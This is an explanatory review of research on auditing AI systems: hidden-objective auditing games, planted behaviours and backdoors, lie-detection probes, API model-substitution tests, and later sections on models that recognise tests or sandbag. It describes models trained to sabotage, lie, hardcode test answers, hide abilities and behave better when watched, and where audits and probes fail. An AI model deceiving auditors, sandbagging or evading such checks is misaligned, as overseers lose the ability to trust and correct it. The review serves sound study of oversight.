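Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) gives a better idea of why the API team failed. Anthropic had AI agents play the same game many times, which people cannot do once they know the answer. A single agent won 13 percent of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42 percent. The agents won mainly because they had interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data, which the API team did not have. In one run, an interpretability tool led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a few test questions confirmed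 it. Anthropic tested the agents on the same game it used to develop them, so the win rates may be too high. The agents also made mistakes that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so the tools may not help human auditors to the same degree.

Even with access to internals, auditors may find a model's behaviours without finding the objective behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a language model, each with a known planted behaviour, and then trained a small add-on that makes any copy describe its own behaviour. They attached the add-on to a replica of the model from the game, which had learned 52 related behaviours. The replica reported 16 of them, compared with two without the add-on, but never mentioned the objective that connected them.

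Queries can be enough to expose a saboteur that makes no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher at Anthropic, who did not know which models were which, classified all five correctly within the allotted two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because thousands of other transcripts obscured the incriminating ones. The researcher identified the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts and did not need access to activations.

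### Comparing tools on 56 models

One game with one model cannot show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses described the planted behaviour.

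With ordinary chat alone, the agent won 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without access to the model's internals. It gave the model plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and a helper model wrote many varied openings. Similar tools with a helper model came second and third. Tools that used activations raised the average win rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. The worst tool was "honesty steering", which shifts activations in a direction associated with honest replies. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads and won only 22.3 percent of its attempts.

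Auditors may still need access to internals. The winning tools count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but they require control over the raw text the model receives, which a public chat page usually doesn't offer. The agent also failed to make full use of what it saw. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have followed up the clue.

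Better tools can also change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, with an improved form of honesty steering, the agent found the behaviour in about 83 to 91 percent of attempts, compared with 42 to 44 percent without steering. This roughly matches the best black-box tool on the same models. But these models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and Sheshadri and colleagues found such models easier to audit than those trained on example conversations. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on succeeded 59 percent of the time across all 56 models. They compare this with 53 percent for the next-best tool, but its lead would be only one point against the 58.0 percent that Sheshadri and colleagues report.

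On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool in the original comparison beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Narrow behaviours can be just as hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), fixed black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it served. In one respect, these experiments probably overstate what auditors can learn from internals. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour by fine-tuning changes a small and fairly legible part of a model, whereas a problem that develops during ordinary training may leave more scattered traces.

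### Trading access for data and computing power

Audits also need queries and computing power, and an auditor may be able to make up for a lack of one resource with more of another. Goyal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this. Their framework is meant for researchers who have full access to a model and already know the right answers:

1. Choose an audit task and a measure of success, such as the average error of an estimate.
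2. Choose several amounts of each resource. The combinations form a grid, and one point on it might be "predictions only, 100 queries, a probe with 10,000 parameters".
3. At each point, train a probe with only those resources and score it on new cases.
4. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score at each point.
5. Draw level curves, which connect combinations with equal scores as contour lines on a map connect places of equal height.

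A level curve connects the combinations of access and other resources that give an auditor the same score. Where the curve slopes, the auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another. Where it runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not change the score. Each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because someone may design a better probe.

Goyal and colleagues applied this to three tasks. They defined access as how much of the model's computation the probe can use, starting with the output and adding hidden layers (the intermediate stages) back towards the input. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. The table shows the effect of increasing each resource.

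| Task and measure | More data | More access | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap (average error) | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with probes of at least 10,000 parameters | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting substituted answers (AUROC) | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, but not with predictions alone | Adds 0.08 with the raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer, almost nothing with the middle one and 0.05 with the first | Rarely helps, except for the smallest probes |
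| Detecting lies (AUROC) | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds 0.13 with the hidden layer nearest the output and at most 0.01 with each further layer | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

**Fairness gaps.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, with widely varying gaps between their average predictions for two groups. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries and the replies. Access to the internals made little difference because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the auditor's main problem is having too few of them. This reasoning probably applies to real hiring tools, even though they are much more complex than classifiers with five input features. It would not apply to explaining why a tool favours one group.

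**Substituted answers.** A dishonest developer receives the auditor's query but returns the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose that input so that the prediction changed but the model's confidence stayed about the same. The probe was given one query and one response at a time, from a classifier not used in its training, and tested on whether it could tell if they matched. With predictions alone, its AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of how much data or computing power it used. A single "yes" or "no" does not show which input produced it. Access to the first hidden layer helped, probably because that layer is closest to the input and still contains details that later layers discard.

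An actual auditor could also send the same query from an anonymous account or look for contradictions across many answers. An auditor with the model's weights could run the query and compare the two responses, which would show whether there had been a substitution if the weights were those of the deployed model. The experiment therefore shows that a single prediction cannot reveal a substitution, but not that every black-box audit would miss one.

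**Lies.** Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive a user who asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise got right. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.92, so adding the layer helped more than using thirty times as many transcripts. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, they reached 0.98.

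The benefit of full access varied between models. When the probe used only the text of the replies, its AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. For Mistral, extra data could also make up for the lack of access to hidden layers. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

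The probes performed much worse on new kinds of lie, such as a model falsely claiming not to know the answer to a dangerous question. With all the data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means they scored a lie above an honest reply only about two times in three. When models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, the probes did no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). More training data made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie at every level of hidden-layer access, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes learned features specific to the lies they were trained on, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. The results on new kinds of lie matter more for audits than the score of 0.99, because an auditor seldom knows in advance how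 a model will lie.

### How far to trust the grid

Two of the three tasks used tiny synthetic classifiers, so their exact numbers should not guide decisions about commercial systems. The level curves have another weakness, because Goyal and colleagues ran each combination of resources 64 times, with different random choices, and plotted the run that scored best on the test set. If the runs were independent and their scores followed a bell curve, the best of 64 would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. An auditor cannot choose a probe this way without already knowing the right answers.

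Picking the best run probably also distorts the comparison between resources. Scores tend to vary more from run to run when data is scarce, so this choice inflates the scores of those combinations most and makes extra data look less useful than it is. In the fairness task, these plots already show data helping more than access, so correcting the bias would probably strengthen that conclusion. Goyal and colleagues also publish curves averaged over all 64 runs, which better show what an auditor could expect.

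The lie-detection task may overstate the value of hidden layers, because the probe without access to them was crude. It received counts of the words and word fragments in the query and the reply, scrambled into a shorter list of numbers, so it had no information about word order. A real auditor without internal access could read the reply, check it against known facts, ask follow-up questions or have another language model judge it. Any of these might narrow the gap between 0.90 and 0.98.

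The grid also stops at activations and excludes gradients, fine-tuning and the weights themselves, so it does not test two of Casper and colleagues' three techniques. It shows diminishing returns from seeing more layers, but not whether returns also diminish when an auditor who can already see activations is allowed to train the model. Taylor and colleagues' experiment suggests that permission to train the model can help a great deal.

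### When internal access is worth having

More access can mislead auditors, who could in principle ignore information they don't need but often can't tell which information that is. Honesty steering led an agent to follow false leads, and on one type of lie, probes that used the model's hidden layers did worse than probes that used only the text and a summary of the output probabilities. Each extra tool also takes time to use, and most outside audits are short.

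The evidence so far suggests that whether an auditor should get white-box access depends on the claim being audited. If the claim concerns how often a system fails or how differently it treats two groups, the auditor should usually ask for more queries first. If a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the auditor has good reason to ask for permission to fine-tune it. For claims about honesty or hidden objectives, activations have helped in some experiments and misled in others, and training data may be just as useful. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. This would also let auditors and companies negotiate, since a company that refuses to reveal activations could offer more queries instead.

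Even full access would not guarantee that an auditor finds every flaw. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant flaws that no efficient test can detect through queries. They proved the same for efficient tests that use the full weights, but only in some simple kinds of model.

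Outside auditors have had almost no opportunity to try these methods on closed frontier models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model, and Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive access to model internals. The experiments above used open models or were run by a company's own researchers, and in most of them someone had planted the problem on purpose. Nobody outside the companies can yet say how well these tools would find a problem that arose by accident in a much larger, closed model.

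## Whether tests show how the system behaves in use

An auditor who has examined a model's weights may still learn little about its effect on users if the company serves them something else. Outsiders can detect some of these mismatches with statistical tests, which have improved since 2024. They have much more trouble finding faults that arise only when the parts of a system work together, and judging evidence that the company or the model can influence.

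### How the two versions come apart

Evaluators who test a model before its release often receive an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights from before the end of training. If the developer then trains it to refuse fewer harmless questions, the model may also refuse fewer harmful ones. The instructions and filters can also differ between testing and use. After an audit, the pharmacy might add a line to its assistant's system prompt that limits replies to 50 words. A warning about alcohol that appeared in every test reply could then disappear, even though the model is the same.

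Companies that run models for customers often compress the weights by storing each number with fewer digits (quantisation), which reduces memory use and running costs. The effect on the answers is usually small but uneven. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several open models with their compressed versions. Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell only from 78.2 to 77.8 percent, but the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent.

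Connecting an AI system to a new tool can make an existing mistake more harmful, even if the system's replies stay the same. If a pharmacy's assistant sometimes confuses two customers, the worst result may be a wrong name in a greeting. Once the pharmacy connects the assistant to its cancellation system, the same mistake could lead to a cancellation for the wrong customer. Companies can make such changes before or after an audit, and they don't always tell their customers.

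On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company recorded the switch in its public changelog, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting it from outside. A customer who had commissioned an audit of the old model and did not read the changelog would have had no reason to doubt that the audit still applied.

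Mismatches can also be accidental. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's replies in 2025 and went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An auditor whose requests all reached properly configured servers would have found nothing wrong.

### Testing which model an API serves

Many people use open models through an API that another company runs. Since the original weights are public, an auditor can run the model independently and compare the replies. Identical replies are too much to expect, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Even with the randomness switched off, Cai and colleagues never got an exact match between commercial APIs and their own copies of two models. The auditor therefore has to compare the overall pattern of replies. Gao, Liang and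 Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. The main set consists of 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model has to continue.
2. Collect an average of ten replies per prompt from the API and ten from the original model, with the same settings. This gives two samples of 250 replies.
3. Take two replies to the same prompt, line them up, and calculate the share of positions at which they have the same character. Do this for pairs within each sample and for pairs with one reply from each.
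4. Add the average similarity within the first sample to the average within the second, and subtract twice the average similarity between the samples. The result is the distance between the API and the original.
5. Find out how large a distance chance alone would produce, by repeatedly drawing two samples from the original model or by shuffling the replies between the two samples. The p-value is the share of these distances that are at least as large as the observed one.
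6. Flag the API if the p-value is below a threshold set in advance.

Suppose that, on average, two replies from the original model agree at 20 percent of positions, two replies from the API at 25 percent, and one reply from each at 21 percent. The distance is 0.20 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.21 = 0.03. If the API served the original model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. The similarity measure in step 3 ignores a lot, including whether two replies mean the same thing, but it works with small samples. A measure that counted only identical replies would need far larger samples, because two long replies are almost never identical.

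In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models. They accepted the weights at either full precision or the common 16-bit precision as genuine, so they counted a rejection only if the p-value was below 0.01 against both. They repeated this with ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least five led to a rejection. For the smaller models, they also used coding tasks and general instructions, with a stricter threshold because running more tests increases the chance of a false alarm.

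The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. With a 1 percent error rate, 31 genuine endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance probably doesn't explain the result. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was at a distance of 0.03 from the original, about as far from it as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited, whose endpoints all passed. Each audit cost less than a dollar and the code is public, so others can repeat the test.

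A flagged endpoint differs from the original but is not necessarily worse or less safe. When Gao and colleagues compared the distances with differences in accuracy on coding tasks, they found only a moderate correlation. An endpoint that passes may still have been changed. In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against compression and hidden watermarks, so it typically missed such a change about one time in four.

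### Small and partial substitutions

Cai and colleagues found the same test much weaker. On smaller models, it detected compressed weights less than 20 percent of the time and usually only about 5 percent of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider. The reason their results are so much worse than those of Gao and colleagues is unclear, since the prompts and settings were similar. The test worked better on larger models, but its detection rate fell to about 5 percent when the researchers mixed replies so that only 20 percent came from the compressed model and the rest were genuine.

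Other text-based methods were no better at detecting compression. Classifiers that can tell different models' writing apart with about 98 percent accuracy were right only about half the time when they compared a model with its compressed version. Asking a model to identify itself revealed at most its family, and a provider can change the answer with a system prompt. A provider that recognises an auditor's standard questions could also answer them with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everyone else. Auditors can make this harder by writing new questions that resemble ordinary use.

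The probabilities a model assigns to each word are much more informative than the words themselves, because even slight changes to the model's weights alter these probabilities. But they also vary a little with hardware and software, and auditors can see them only if the provider discloses them. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock disclosed none in March 2025. Secure hardware or cryptography would give stronger proof of which model ran, but this also requires the provider's cooperation.

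An outsider can't compare a closed model with its original weights, but can use the developer's API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. On mathematics and science tests, one service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave statistically different answers from the official ones. The paper warns that passing such a test doesn't prove a service supplies the model it claims to, since the test covers only the sampled questions. This approach also can't show whether the official API matches what the developer gave its evaluators, unless the evaluators kept a sample of replies from their tests.

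Substitution, where a provider runs a different model from the one it claims, is also harder to detect because honest providers choose different temperatures (how random the choice of words is), repetition penalties and default instructions, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish the effects of these choices from substitution. It assumes that an honest setting shifts all replies together, whereas a substitute model adds individual replies that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write.

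The auditor runs the claimed model and measures how surprising each reply is to it. The surprise of a single word is the negative logarithm of its probability. For a whole reply, the score is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores of all replies average about zero, which removes most of the shared shift. Finally, the auditor counts the replies that score above 3 and compares that number with the counts that 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the same model produce.

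With 200 requests, this method detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, recalibrated to tolerate the same legitimate configurations, never detected a 10 percent substitution. The new method's developers made this comparison, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

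In a test reported in *API-TAIL*, researchers replaced 10 percent of the replies of Qwen3.8-27B with replies from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, under ordinary user settings. The method detected the substitution 69 percent of the time when the old model's replies came from one provider, but never when they came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. An auditor who gets a negative result therefore can't rule out substitution by a closely related model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts, using 16 models from ten families.

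The two research teams also disagree about what counts as the same model. Gao and colleagues treat 8-bit compression as a deviation, while *API-TAIL* accepts endpoints with one kind of 8-bit weights as honest. An auditor has to decide which definition to use before testing. Mild compression hardly matters to a customer who wants fluent summaries, but an auditor who reports that a model refuses dangerous requests should check that the compressed version still refuses them.

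### Noticing changes after the audit

Checking whether a system has changed takes fewer resources than identifying the model. Chauvin and colleagues look for short prompts for which a model's two most likely first words are nearly tied. With randomness set to its minimum, a model should always give the same first word, but on these prompts tiny numerical differences make it alternate between the two. Even a slight change to the weights is likely to break the tie, so that one word appears every time.

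Using three replies to one prompt would produce many false alarms, because all three will begin with the same word a quarter of the time even if the two words are still equally likely. The researchers therefore use five independent prompts. The chance that this happens on all five is (1/4)^5, or about one in a thousand.

In laboratory tests, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, and a year of hourly checks cost $2.20. Gao and colleagues' test reached 0.61 at a similar cost. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog directly confirmed one of them. The method detects changes but doesn't identify what changed, so the other seven could have been changes to the model, compression or server software.

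An auditor could record such a baseline on the last day of the audit and publish it with the report, so that anyone could check whether the findings still apply. This would be an inexpensive form of continuous auditing. But about a fifth of the endpoints the researchers examined had no suitable prompts. The method also uses only the first word of replies to very short prompts, so it would probably miss a new filter that acts only on questions about medicines, or a new tool that very short prompts never trigger.

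### Faults in the combination of parts

An AI system can fail even when each part passes its own test, because a test of one part has to assume what the other parts will send it. Suppose a pharmacy's assistant uses a search tool to find leaflets and a model to summarise them. The leaflets contain every necessary warning, the search tool always finds the right leaflet, and the model accurately summarises any text it receives. But the search tool passes on only the first 300 words, so the assistant leaves out the warning for people with kidney disease, which is in the last paragraph. Neither auditor found this fault, because the auditor of the search tool checked only that it found the right leaflet, and the auditor of the model supplied complete leaflets.

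Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the research on auditing such connections. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treated the integration of a system as central to the audit. The connections fall into three groups:

- **Between components of one system.** An auditor might check whether patient records reach a diagnostic model in the right format.
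- **Between a system and its surroundings.** An auditor might study how doctors use the system's advice when they decide whom to treat first.
- **Between two AI systems.** An auditor might examine what happens when a language model's summaries feed a tool that predicts patients' risks.

Only 15 of the 58 documents (25.9 percent) discuss involving outside vendors directly in an audit, and then mainly to supply information. This gap is serious because evidence is often split between companies. In the pharmacy example, the developer knows how the model handles incomplete text and the pharmacy knows that its search tool cuts leaflets short, so neither would discover the fault without the other's information. Davis and colleagues found that providers and the companies that build on their models rarely worked together to trace risks between them. In an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, outside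 partners had supplied data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could examine.

The 25.9 percent figure comes from research papers, not from audits in practice. Nearly two-thirds of the documents propose a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one, and the review leaves out work that appeared after its literature search in November 2024. It is still a useful indication of what researchers have neglected. Even within this selected group, few documents assess qualities specific to integration. Only 10.3 percent look at compatibility, which includes whether software versions and data formats fit together, and 6.9 percent look at oversight, meaning who has the authority to make decisions. Some documents present measurements of a model as evidence about a whole system. For example, an audit of skin-cancer classifiers reported only measures like the model's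 sensitivity.

Auditors can address this by testing the complete system as customers use it. In the example, a question from a customer with kidney disease would expose the missing warning. But such tests are noisier, because every added part is another source of variation. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. A wrong reply also doesn't show which part caused it, and auditors can't try every configuration. Seven parts with three versions each can be combined in 3^7, or 2,187, ways. It is probably best to test the whole system to find faults and test the parts to locate them.

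### Why a single explanation proves little

Companies can shape an auditor's evidence by choosing how to explain their system's decisions. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan applicant, and the bank explains that the applicant's savings were too low. The applicant can check that the savings are low and that the application was rejected, but Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that these checks cannot rule out discrimination. They compare the bank to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes.

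Their proof divides an applicant's details into legitimate ones, such as savings, and forbidden ones, such as nationality. For any single decision, some rule that uses only the legitimate details would give the same result. For a yes-or-no decision, exactly half of all possible legitimate rules would, since each rule has an opposite that gives the other answer. A dishonest bank can therefore decide by nationality and present an explanation that fits a legitimate rule. The explanation is consistent with everything the applicant can see, so examining that one case more closely will not expose the bank. A single prediction was also too little evidence in Goyal and colleagues' experiment on substituted answers.

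Further queries help because an explanation implies something about other cases. If low savings were sufficient for rejection, the bank should also reject other applicants with equally low savings. A loan to one of them is evidence that the explanation was false or incomplete. Le Merrer and Trédan define a stricter test, in which the auditor looks for an incoherent pair, meaning two applicants with identical legitimate details who receive different decisions. A system that ignores the forbidden details would treat both applicants the same, so a single pair proves that the system uses forbidden information, provided its decisions aren't random and the auditor has recorded all the legitimate details. Every system that uses the forbidden details has at least one such pair.

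The difficulty is finding an incoherent pair, meaning two customer records that differ only in forbidden details but lead to different decisions. The researchers trained 30 neural networks on a German dataset of bank customers and replaced details they treated as forbidden with realistic values from other customers. The table shows how often the decision changed and how many independent pairs an auditor would have to test, at that rate, for a 99 or 99.9 percent chance of finding at least one incoherent pair.

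| Detail changed | Decisions that changed | Pairs for 99% | Pairs for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner status | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

(The paper gives the numbers in the last column as those for 99 percent confidence, with age and employment exchanged, but they don't follow from its measured rates.)

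An auditor with an agreement could manage these numbers, but a rejected applicant perhaps could not, because the bank could block them after a few attempts. The numbers also depend on how often the system discriminates. If changing nationality altered one decision in 10,000, the auditor would need about 46,000 pairs for a 99 percent chance of finding one. The test also misses indirect discrimination, however many pairs the auditor tries. If the bank treats postcode as a legitimate factor and uses it to avoid lending to immigrants, two applicants with the same postcode will get the same decision, so the test will find nothing.

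An auditor who can run the bank's model doesn't have to rely on the bank's explanation, but still needs to confirm that the bank uses this model to make its decisions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than with real users. Evaluators told NPR in September 2026 that this concerned them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models were becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching. NPR's report gives no figures for how often current models recognise tests or how much their behaviour then changes.

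An audit can understate a model's failure rate if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of the auditor's questions as tests and answers none of those harmfully, but gives harmful replies to 1 percent of the questions it takes to be real. Of 3,000 test questions, it takes 300 to be real and answers about three of them harmfully. The auditor reports a failure rate of 0.1 percent, while users experience a rate of up to 1 percent. A test ten times larger would find about 30 failures and give the same wrong estimate with a narrower margin of error. The auditor could correct the estimate by dividing it by the share of questions the model did not recognise as tests, but would have to know that share.

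Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and an auditor who can read it may find remarks about being in a test. The share of replies with such remarks probably underestimates how often the model recognises a test, since a model can recognise one without saying so. Comparing test results with behaviour in real use would be more informative, but requires records that companies seldom share. Auditors can also base their questions on real conversations, which should make the tests harder to recognise.

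A failure during a test remains good evidence, but auditors should discount good behaviour, because recognising a test would normally make a model behave better. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. That makes deliberate plots less of a worry, but training could also teach a model to behave well in situations that resemble tests without giving it any such goal.

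### Models that hide their abilities

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes tests of dangerous abilities misleading in a similar way. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, two of the five models were sandbagging. Before they could train the models, the investigators missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models. After training, they judged two of the five correctly, fewer than the three they would have got right by clearing every model without investigating.

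How much the investigators could learn depended on their access and on how well the models concealed their abilities. In an earlier trial with simpler models, reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked, although these methods missed one sandbagging model. In the main game, the same methods misled the team. The investigators also struggled to check and interpret the warnings from their probes, so they were unsure which to trust. After the game, the researchers tried several other ways of interpreting activations, and some looked promising. By then they knew which models were sandbagging, so this is weak evidence that the methods would have worked in a real audit.

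Training was the most useful form of access, but the single correct answer that restored a model's hidden ability had to come from the test on which the model was sandbagging. Training on other tests, where the models weren't sandbagging, did not work, nor did training them not to refuse requests. An auditor therefore needs correct answers to the same test on which a model may be underperforming. These are easy to get for multiple-choice questions, but could be much harder to get for open-ended tasks, which the game did not include, and for tasks that no available expert can solve.

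Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, without first trying to detect it. An auditor who wants to know what a model could do if misused can then report the score after training without determining whether the model was sandbagging before. That question does matter to an auditor who has to judge whether the model or its developer is trustworthy, but the game offers little help in answering it.

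The results also may not carry over to sandbagging that develops by accident. The researchers trained their models to underperform, as a malicious developer might. If a model instead arrived at this behaviour through its own reasoning, its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, or the model could adapt and resist attempts to bring out its abilities. The trial and the main game together included only ten models and one team of investigators, too few to calculate an error rate that auditors could use in their reports.

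## What documents, data and records of use reveal

An auditor with outside-the-box access can find out how a system came to behave as it does, what has happened to its users, and what the company knew at release. No number of test queries can settle these questions. But the company wrote most of this evidence, or decided what to record, so the auditor has to assess the record-keeping along with the system.

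*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists what a company's own auditors could examine, including organisation charts, safety policies, staff interviews, incident records, logs and code. Internal auditors report to the board and can in principle see everything, while outsiders usually see only a selection. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, to stay valid longest because these arrangements seldom change, while findings about a model go out of date fastest.

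### How the developer trained the model

Suppose the pharmacy's language model scores 95 percent on a licensing exam for pharmacists. The model may know a lot about medicines, or its training data may have included the exam and its answers. An auditor who has the training data can search it for the exam. Outsiders rarely have even a summary of the data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that none of the 13 companies they examined adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

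Searching the training data for an exam can also mislead an auditor. An auditor who looks for the exact wording will miss a translated or paraphrased copy. If the developer built the model on top of another company's, the developer may have only the data from the last stage of training. And a copy of the exam in the data doesn't prove that the model memorised it, so the auditor should also write new questions.

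Auditors need to know about training methods because the same behaviour can have different causes. Developers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. If a developer penalised a model in training for writing about cheating, for example, the model may have stopped cheating or may only have stopped mentioning it, and the transcripts could look the same in both cases.

A company's first answer to an auditor may be wrong even if the company is cooperating. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an example. Anthropic initially told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its own report. METR would probably have repeated the mistake if it had accepted the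 first written answer.

### Internal tests and the decisions that followed

Internal test results show an auditor what the company knew before release, including the worst result anyone obtained and how hard the testers tried. A summary can hide much of this. Suppose the pharmacy tries its assistant on 12 simulated customers and three get dangerous advice. Staff rewrite the system prompt and rerun those three cases, which now pass. They report 12 passes out of 12 in the summary, although nobody has checked whether the new prompt broke any of the other nine. To notice this, the auditor needs the dated results of every run, and ideally a list of the tests that staff planned before the first one.

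Records of design and safety decisions can explain why a fault exists. For example, a design document might show that the pharmacy imposed its 50-word limit on replies to save money, even though one of its pharmacists objected that the limit would cut out the warnings about alcohol. The fault then looks like a risk the company knowingly accepted.

The absence of an objection from the records proves much less than a recorded objection, because people often argue in conversation and write down only the outcome. Policies can also mislead, since they describe what staff should do, which may differ from what they do. Auditors can check whether staff followed a policy by comparing records made for different purposes. If a company requires safety approval before a change, but the software's change history dates a new filter to 3 March and the approval is from 10 March, the company did not follow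 its own procedure.

### Logs, incident records and staff interviews

Logs of use show what people ask, which an auditor's own questions can only imitate. If a system advises customers about medicines, for example, an auditor would look there to find out how many forget to mention one they take. But logs usually end with the conversation, so the auditor can't see whether a customer followed bad advice. The company may also have deleted older logs, or never recorded the questions that a filter blocked.

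Gomez and colleagues therefore propose that auditors check whether the logs capture the relevant interactions. An external auditor could send 50 questions from ordinary accounts and look for them in the logs. If the logs were missing a random 10 percent of conversations, the chance of finding all 50 would be about one in 200 (0.9^50). A company that deletes only embarrassing conversations could still pass this test, unless some of the 50 questions produced embarrassing replies.

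An auditor can learn from incident records which failures reached users and how quickly the company responded. Counts of incidents are harder to interpret. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counted up to 435 in a single month, so the two counts evidently cover different things. Neither is adjusted for growth in AI use, so the increase in the database's count doesn't establish that systems became less safe.

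A company with no recorded incidents may have failed to notice them. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous material, that it had not noticed earlier. An auditor who asked for incident records during those months would have found nothing about it. In its 2025 review, METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, because this would make a claim to have found none more convincing.

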